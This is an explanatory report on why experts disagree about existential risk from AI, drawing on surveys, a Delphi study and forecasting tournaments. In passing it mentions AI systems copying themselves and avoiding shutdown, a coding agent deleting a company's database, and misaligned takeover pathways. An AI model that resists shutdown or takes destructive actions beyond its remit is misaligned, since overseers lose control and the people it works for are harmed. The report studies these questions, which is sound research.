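According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted the respondents, rather than statements, into five groups using latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, at 41%, was "ambivalent" and saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were "ambiguous", 21% were positive, 10% were sceptical, and almost nobody was indifferent. The questions covered AI's risks and benefits in general, so experts might still form two camps over existential risk, but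 Field's correlations aren't enough to establish that they do.

### Would they worry more if they knew more?

Field also asked his respondents about AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two theses behind Yudkowsky and Bostrom's account. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. He suggests that people who want to communicate AI safety effectively should begin by explaining them.

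Some of these experts may be unconcerned because nobody has explained the arguments to them. But the same pattern would appear if concern came first, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

An audience at Harvard suggests how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience weren't AI researchers as a group, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced in the meantime. Still, if their knowledge and worry had been measured only after the event, the event might have been given far too much credit for both.

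Occupation could also explain part of the pattern, since Field found that answers differed between occupations. Someone who works on AI safety will learn the vocabulary on the job, may have taken the job because of the danger, and works with colleagues who share that concern. A researcher in another area may have none of these reasons to learn the term or to worry. Comparing people with the same occupation would help, but dividing 111 respondents by both occupation and familiarity leaves very few in each group.

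Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. An engineer might understand that a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, without having heard this called instrumental convergence. Familiarity with AI safety also depends on how broadly researchers define it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described it to machine learning researchers as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. These researchers reported moderate familiarity on average, and 68% wanted the field to have a higher priority. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research. People can evidently support safety work without knowing the terms researchers use to describe an AI takeover.

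An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Organisers would randomly assign half of a group of researchers to read a clear introduction to instrumental convergence and the other half to read something unrelated, then ask everyone about the risk. If the first half were more concerned than the second, that would be evidence that knowledge matters. If they weren't, the unconcerned experts may have better counterarguments than Field's survey suggested, or the introduction may have been bad.

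### What the two sides believe about machines

*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) uses interviews instead of a questionnaire. They come from the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The study used several language models to break the guests' arguments into chains of reasoning, and sorted the premises into four kinds: definitions, facts, claims about cause and effect, and moral judgements. It aimed to find the step in the reasoning where people who fear AI and people who don't start to disagree.

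On existential risk, guests differed mainly in their causal premises, specifically their beliefs about design and emergence. If an AI system's behaviour comes from its design, engineers can decide what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. But if important behaviour emerges from a complex system without anyone planning it, engineers may not foresee a dangerous goal or be able to remove it. The study found no significant disagreement about moral values, and nobody argued that extinction would be acceptable.

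This resembles Field's contrast between a controllable tool and an uncontrollable agent, and it seems likely to cause disagreement about misaligned takeover. For instance, someone who is sure that engineers would notice and remove an unwanted tendency to seek influence will reject Christiano's Part II.

Podcasts are unlikely to provide a representative range of opinion, because hosts choose the guests, who are usually famous and often have companies or books to promote. Guests also answer different questions, so a premise may be missing from an interview only because the host didn't ask about it. People leave out obvious steps when they talk, and a language model that turns a rambling answer into an orderly argument may add steps the speaker never had in mind. Using several models helps catch mistakes made by one of them, but not misreadings they share.

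The study also can't show that the premise about emergence is a crux. A guest might have already decided that AI is safe and come up with an argument about good design only when Fridman asked why. To check, someone would have to change a guest's mind about emergence and see whether their estimate of the risk changed too.

Even if concern about misaligned AI depends on one's view of emergence, concern about some other pathways does not. A coup or gradual disempowerment could happen without AI having goals that nobody intended. Someone who believes engineers will always fully control their systems therefore has no reason to expect an AI takeover, but still has good reason to worry about who the engineers work for.

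## Do experts converge when they see each other's answers?

In the surveys described so far, researchers mostly answered alone, so some of their disagreements could be misunderstandings that would disappear if they read each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. In it, 272 experts on AI risk gave ratings in up to three rounds and saw the panel's ratings and comments between rounds. The experts often agreed about who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who should deal with them, but not about how likely a catastrophe is or which danger is most worrying. The paper doesn't compare ratings across rounds, so it's unclear whether the experts' views moved closer together.

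### How the study worked

The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nearly half of those who named a type of employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at large firms.

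In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, other people's anonymous comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments, and could revise their answers. They did the same in November with the October results. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 categories of risk, from toxic content to AI systems with goals that conflict with ours. The categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that had grown by 2026 to cover 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

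For each category, experts estimated how much harm AI would do by September 2030. The team defined five levels of severity across ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but possibly severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
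| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

The scale has no level for a loss of, say, $50 billion. After a pilot test, the team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year, and this left a gap. One expert asked which level to choose for losses in the gap. A few of the published comments, which may all be by the same person, put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion, so at least one expert may have been using a different scale from the others.

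Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, which gives both a probability of catastrophic harm and an average severity from 1 to 5. Two experts can have the same average but disagree about the chance of catastrophe. For example, an expert who gives 50% each to "substantial" and "severe" has an average of 3.5 and sees a 0% chance of catastrophic harm. An expert who gives 10% each to "negligible" and "minor", 20% to "substantial", 40% to "severe" and 20% to "catastrophic" also has an average of 3.5, but sees a 20% chance of catastrophic harm.

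Experts did this for two possible futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The team deliberately kept the second description short, and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### How likely did they think a catastrophe was?

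These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five categories closest to the pathways in this report:

| Category | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that is good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, for example) | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others) | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
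| Power centralisation (AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands) | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals) | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The order of these five is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps considerably with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%).

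The ranking of risks also depends on whether you use average severity or the probability of catastrophe. By average severity, the five worst risks include false information, whose probability of catastrophe is only 12.8%, but not misalignment. Experts apparently expected false information to do a lot of moderate harm, and thought misalignment was more likely to do either very little harm or a great deal. The probability of the worst level of harm is more relevant to existential catastrophe than the average.

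Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. If these were 18 independent dangers with a 10% chance each, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single AI-assisted biological attack could count under several categories.

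The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to help with every category. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. This could mean that they consider these problems easier to solve, or just that high estimates have more room to fall. Even with mitigations, they still put the probability at 5% or more for every category.

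### Where the experts agreed

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. The groups included AI developers, governments and regulators, companies that provide computing power, AI users, and the public. Ratings ran from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable" or "primarily responsible"). The team called a result a consensus only if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

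Suppose 20 experts rate how responsible governments are for dealing with misaligned AI. Here are four ways it could turn out:

| Ratings | Median | Within one point | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 say 5, 6 say 4, 1 says 2 | 5 | 95% | 65% | Yes |
| 13 say 5, 4 say 4, 3 say 1 | 5 | 85% | 65% | No |
| 6 say 2, 8 say 3, 6 say 4 | 3 | 100% | 40% | No |
| 11 say 5, 8 say 4, 1 says 2 | 5 | 95% | 55% | No |

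In the second row, three dissenters are enough to prevent a consensus. In the third, nobody is far from the median, but the panel is spread over three ratings. The result in the last row depends on which part of the paper you follow, because a supplement requires only 50% of the panel to choose the median rating, instead of 60%. Some chart captions mention only the 90% condition, which the panel in the third row would also meet. The exact number of results that counted as a consensus therefore shouldn't be given too much weight.

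The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the results met the consensus rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They generally considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and companies that provide computing power and data the least vulnerable. For most risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, but also a high level to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

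The scale may account for some of this agreement. An expert who thinks the public is very vulnerable and one who thinks it is extremely vulnerable both have to answer 5, while people with slightly different opinions in the middle can choose 2, 3 or 4. But the agreement can't be entirely artificial, since experts could have chosen opposite ends of the scale and mostly didn't.

Some disagreements about responsibility seem to be about what the word means. One expert rated governments only "minimally responsible" for addressing fraud, because their job is to hold others responsible. Another, writing about AI that works better for some groups than for others, raised the rating for governments to "highly responsible" because only they can set binding standards. These two experts might want governments to do the same things.

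### Where they did not agree

Saeri and colleagues did not test whether the experts had reached a consensus on severity. They thought the usual consensus thresholds were unsuitable for answers given as probability distributions, so they reported averages instead. That choice is defensible, but it means the 21.5% risk estimate is an average and doesn't show what most of the experts think.

The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities makes it possible to estimate how far apart the experts were. It is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 experts in that category answered:

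standard deviation ≈ standard error × √n ≈ 2.4 × √120 ≈ 26 points

This spread is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, a number of experts must have been far above the mean and many below it. For instance, if 90 experts had said 6% and 30 had said 68%, the mean and spread would be about the same as the real ones. The true distribution is surely less tidy, but the experts clearly did not all settle near one figure. The team reports that median severity clustered around "substantial", while experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

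One expert's comment suggests how different threat models could produce this divergence. The expert expected many AI systems with narrow goals, such as maximising a company's profit or running a power grid, to cause many smaller harms over the next five years. They wrote that their answer would have been more polarised if they had expected a single superintelligence, because such a system would either be aligned or cause a catastrophe. Experts can't determine which of these scenarios to expect just from seeing that someone else gave the "catastrophic" outcome a 30% probability.

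The experts were also divided about which risks concerned them most. All of them could choose up to three of the 24 categories, including those outside their own field. These were the most popular:

| Top concern | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
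| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If every expert had picked three of the 24 categories at random, each category would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. About twice that share chose the most popular concern, so the choices weren't random, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out.

As in the 2020 survey of safety researchers, the categories may make the experts look more divided than they are. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, and "loss of consensus reality" covers AI-generated misinformation that leaves people without shared facts. Someone who fears that AI will destroy public debate could choose either or both. Between 22% and 44% of the experts chose at least one of the two as a top concern, depending on how many chose both. A single combined category might have come first.

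### Did anyone change their mind?

The direct test for convergence is whether the ratings of the 214 people who finished were closer together in November than in September. Including people who dropped out would mix changes of opinion with changes in who was answering. The team considered judging consensus by whether ratings had stabilised, but decided this would be harder for readers to interpret. It has put its data online, so others could compare the two months if the files include each round's ratings.

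The best evidence so far comes from the comments in the supplement. Some experts changed their ratings because of what they had read. One first rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting, then changed this to highly vulnerable after agreeing with other people's comments. Another revised their scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that severe harm could often result from developers cutting corners to keep up.

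Others did not move toward the group's view. "I stand by my prior estimates," one expert wrote about the risk of people relying too much on AI. Another saw that the panel had given the same risk low ratings and raised several of their own, because they thought their colleagues were underestimating the danger.

On misalignment, the AI-generated summary reported that some experts thought AI had no real goals of its own. One expert replied that this took the word "goal" too literally. A coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to complete a task is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, even if it doesn't have goals in the way a person does. In this case, the feedback helped identify what the disagreement was about, but didn't necessarily settle it.

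These comments show that feedback could change an expert's mind, but not how often it did. The team chose them partly for clarity and variety, and an expert who moved towards the median may not have left a comment.

Comparing the rounds would not fully answer the question either. The survey filled in experts' earlier answers to save time, so an unchanged rating could mean that an expert had reconsidered and kept it or had just clicked through. Experts may also have responded to events during the study. One cited the release of Sora 2, a video generator. Separating the effect of feedback from the effects of news and extra time to think would have required a second group that answered three times without seeing anyone else's ratings.

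### Why this is not a forecast of existential catastrophe

A million deaths would be horrifying, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world economic output. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers losing $100,000-a-year jobs for a year would count as catastrophic on this scale, even in a future where most people were flourishing.

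The catastrophic level includes some outcomes that could be existential, such as human extinction and permanent authoritarian rule, but nobody can tell from the ratings how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities reflects these rather than financial losses. Forecasting tournaments have used much stricter thresholds. Saeri and colleagues cite one that required 800 million deaths, and say that tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest of these is about one-sixtieth of 21.5%. The tournaments also had different participants, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

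The categories also don't correspond to pathways. Some, like competitive dynamics, are causes that could contribute to many different catastrophes. For example, a company might rush to release a model, regulators might fail to stop it, and the model might turn out to have goals of its own and hack into a power grid. This one chain of events would involve competitive dynamics, governance failure, misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

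Experts had to decide whether to count harm that a risk causes indirectly, by leading to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other dangers, such as racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of causing harm because they thought other categories covered its consequences better. If both had used the same approach, their ratings might have been quite different, even with no change in what either expected to happen.

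The pathways in this report also span several categories. A misaligned takeover could involve misalignment, dangerous capabilities and risks from many interacting systems. Gradual disempowerment could come under loss of human agency, power centralisation or inequality and unemployment. One expert cited gradual disempowerment as part of the reason for giving loss of human agency a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Others with the same worry may have recorded it under power centralisation. Adding up the categories therefore wouldn't show how likely the panel thought either pathway was.

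### Who was rating what?

The team could track responses to two of its recruitment methods, direct invitations and suggestions from other participants. Of the 826 people it invited in these ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

Another problem is that experts rated only their own fields. This kept them from guessing about subjects they didn't understand, but it also meant that partly different groups rated different risks. Raters gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations, the same as dangerous capabilities. The 34 experts who rated environmental harm said they knew about AI's effects on the environment, and they may well have chosen that subject because it troubled them. When the whole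 panel picked its top concerns, environmental harm was not among the five chosen most often.

This could mean that the specialists exaggerated the danger or that everyone else underestimated it. The team could compare the answers of people who rated both categories to see whether the risks themselves differ or only the people rating them, but the comparison would be imprecise because there were so few experts on the environment.

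### Disagreements that more rounds may not settle

Saeri and colleagues conclude that their method exposed some disagreements without resolving them. They think better evidence could in principle settle disputes about vulnerability, which are mostly about facts, but that disputes about responsibility are mostly about values. For example, people may disagree about whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do, partly because they disagree about how much blame indirect causes deserve.

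The probability of catastrophe is also a factual matter, but experts have little evidence for estimating it for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, because there are no past catastrophes of these kinds to estimate their frequency from. Cybercrime, by contrast, already has a record of losses. The team suggests that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not.

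The study gives no probability of an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't fill the gap in Delphi research that Beard and colleagues noted in 2020. To estimate that probability, a panel would need to rate outcomes from which humanity could never recover separately from lesser catastrophes, and over a much longer period than five years. To find out which pathways the experts expect, researchers would also have to give them all the same complete scenarios, from the development of the AI to the final loss of control or life.

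## Does debate between opposed experts bring them closer?

Panellists in a Delphi study can read an opponent's comment and move on without answering it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which develops ways to improve forecasts, has tried to make opponents engage more closely. In 2022, it ran a tournament that rewarded people for persuading each other about existential risks. In 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent two months working out why. On AI, the two sides ended both projects almost as far apart as they began.

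### The persuasion tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives both to forecast well and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

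Some participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the designers hoped that teams competing for money would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, and that the two groups would converge on good forecasts.

These were the median forecasts of what AI would cause by 2100:

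| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for the other causes of extinction the tournament covered, such as nuclear weapons, but the gap was much larger for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People can look for confirmation more comfortably when making long-range forecasts, because they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants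 most worried about AI did make particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The extreme long-range forecasts could also come from a sincere belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it passes some level of ability. Someone who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The belief less easily explains the forecasters' mistake about other people's forecasts.

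Some readers of the results blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, was unprepared to argue with people who thought recent progress in AI was hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people take AI risk seriously, that he had mostly forgotten some smart people held that view.

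### Did the next three years show who was right?

By mid-2025, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it compared them with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

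| AI achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the same advances in language models probably contributed to every result, so these aren't four independent tests. The experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

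Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individually, neither did better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. Cautious forecasts score well on such questions, so they may be a poor test of someone who expects a sudden break with the past.

Even a clear win for the experts on AI benchmarks would not show that their extinction forecasts were better. Imagine an expert and a superforecaster whose overall estimates are close to the real medians:

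| | Chance of fast AI progress | Extinction risk if fast | Extinction risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Superforecaster | 10% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.37% |

AI progress then turns out to be fast. The expert's estimate doubles to 6% and the superforecaster's nearly triples to 1%. Although the superforecaster was more wrong about AI progress and adjusts by a larger factor, the gap between their estimates grows from 2.6 percentage points to 5. They still disagree about what fast progress leads to, which no benchmark measures.

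In the tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Two months with an opponent

FRI designed its next project partly to find out whether people would converge if they engaged with each other more deeply. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project at length in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), an article on the project, later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

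In April and May 2023, 11 "sceptics" worked with 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who in the tournament had all put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. FRI recruited the concerned group from AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, and expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

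The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems ruled over a large and prosperous human population would not count. The forecasts therefore leave out many cases of gradual disempowerment and any takeover that spared most people.

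Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's views before the two looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading that argued for taking AI risk seriously, and question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. If exposure to the other side's arguments were enough to change people's minds, the sceptics should have changed theirs more than the concerned participants did.

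These are each group's estimates of the risk by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because of how policymakers or the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project started, and governments were beginning to talk about regulation. A fourth had learned more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose, and a fifth gave no explanation.

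The sixth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". Under the project's definition, this person could lower their estimate of existential catastrophe without becoming more hopeful about who would control the future. Apparent convergence on the size of the risk may therefore reflect a change in the pathway an expert expects.

The two sides seemed to understand each other. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' case largely matched the opponents' own. Sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard and that many things would have to go wrong in sequence for humanity to die out by 2100. The concerned group argued that nobody knows how to make AI reliably share human goals, that companies have reasons to be careless, and that humanity's survival depends on many things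 going right.

Poor communication is unlikely to be the main reason for the remaining gap, which was more than a hundredfold. It may have played some part, because some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Participants could also have been able to repeat an argument without appreciating its strength.

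Rosenberg and colleagues think beliefs that have little to do with AI are part of the explanation. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, and a debate about AI is unlikely to change how much someone trusts such arguments.

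Adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to change minds more often, although people rarely switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, and about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars had the advantage of being able to run studies together to find out when each side's theory held, which nobody can do for human extinction.

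### Newcomers may be easier to persuade

People who haven't heard the arguments before may respond more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides some evidence from a Harvard audience in March 2026, whose mean estimate of the risk was 50.5% on arrival. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

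Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The mean estimate rose to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Two of the 10 self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

This was closer to a persuasive talk than a debate, since no second speaker defended the opposite view. Soares based the talk on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his self-selected audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him when they answered again. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. It had no control group, and it measured opinions immediately after the event, so it can't show how long the changes lasted. Ten experts are also too few to establish that experts respond differently.

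Even so, the difference between newcomers and everyone else may help explain the FRI results. The sceptics in 2023 had already spent months on existential risks in the tournament, and the concerned participants worked on AI or related questions. If arguments have most of their effect the first time someone hears them, a debate between opponents who already know the arguments will probably change little.

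### Measuring a crux

The participants may not have persuaded each other, but they worked with FRI's staff to list about 250 possible cruxes, meaning things that could change their minds. Nearly all were developments that might happen by 2030. The participants gave quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on four more detailed questions. For each possible crux, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

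Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn about existential risk from the answer. A question may have a low value if it asks about a shocking but very unlikely event, or about a likely event that would hardly change the person's estimate. They used a logarithmic scale because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%.

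Their example is an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from the other figures, because the two possibilities have to average out to 20%:

risk if it doesn't happen = (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% ≈ 15.7%

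A standard measure of uncertainty, called entropy, reproduces the value that Rosenberg and colleagues give for this crux. It is zero when someone is certain and highest when they think the chances are 50–50:

uncertainty(p) = −p × log₁₀(p) − (1 − p) × log₁₀(1 − p)

Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It will be 0.2575 if AI shows the dangerous abilities and 0.1887 if it doesn't. (Bad news makes her less certain, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is.) The value of the crux is the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to fall:

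value = 0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887) ≈ 0.0045

Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173 of Alice's uncertainty. The crux is worth only about 2% of that, but this is similar to the value of some of the concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes.

Many questions had no value. In an example from FRI's data files, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. She put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened, so learning the answer would not change her estimate.

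### What would change their minds?

Here are some of the results. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row may come from different people:

| Development by 2030 | Its probability (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if it doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
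| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Government requires tests of AI before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The last row shows that a large disagreement isn't necessarily a crux. The two sides had very different expectations about compulsory testing, but the median member of each group would have given the same estimate of the risk whether or not testing became compulsory. The same was true of whether the US economy would grow unusually quickly before 2030, which people often treat as an important sign of where AI is heading.

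Learning the answer to the question about self-copying AI would bring the two sides closer than any other question would, but only slightly. For a typical pair with one person from each group, it would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical, nearly perfect crux. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They differ because one sees a 1% chance of such a transformation and the other a 44% chance. In 2030, they will agree almost completely. None of the project's questions came close to this.

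The gap in percentage points understates how much the sceptics might move. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at about 25%. The concerned group's median would then be 25 times the sceptics', down from about 250 times at the start of the project. The sceptics didn't expect to move much because they considered this discovery very unlikely.

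Mathematics also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. A person's current estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might have later. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because that possibility alone would contribute more than 0.1% to the average. The small expected changes therefore don't prove that the sceptics were stubborn.

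Other questions, or several of these in combination, might have explained more of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that assumed two or more of the developments had happened. They also warn that participants could have read the same question differently. Someone who fears AI might imagine a system that resists shutdown by holding off a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless program that meets the criteria on a technicality.

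Some cruxes were about whether other people would change their minds. The concerned group would learn a lot if alignment researchers did, and the sceptics would learn a lot if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants assume that people they trust would change their minds only in response to important new evidence. That assumption is reasonable for an individual, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group may respond slowly to evidence that each member would find persuasive.

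### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two sides were much closer when FRI asked them about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included human extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median probability that at least one of these outcomes would happen in the next thousand years was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

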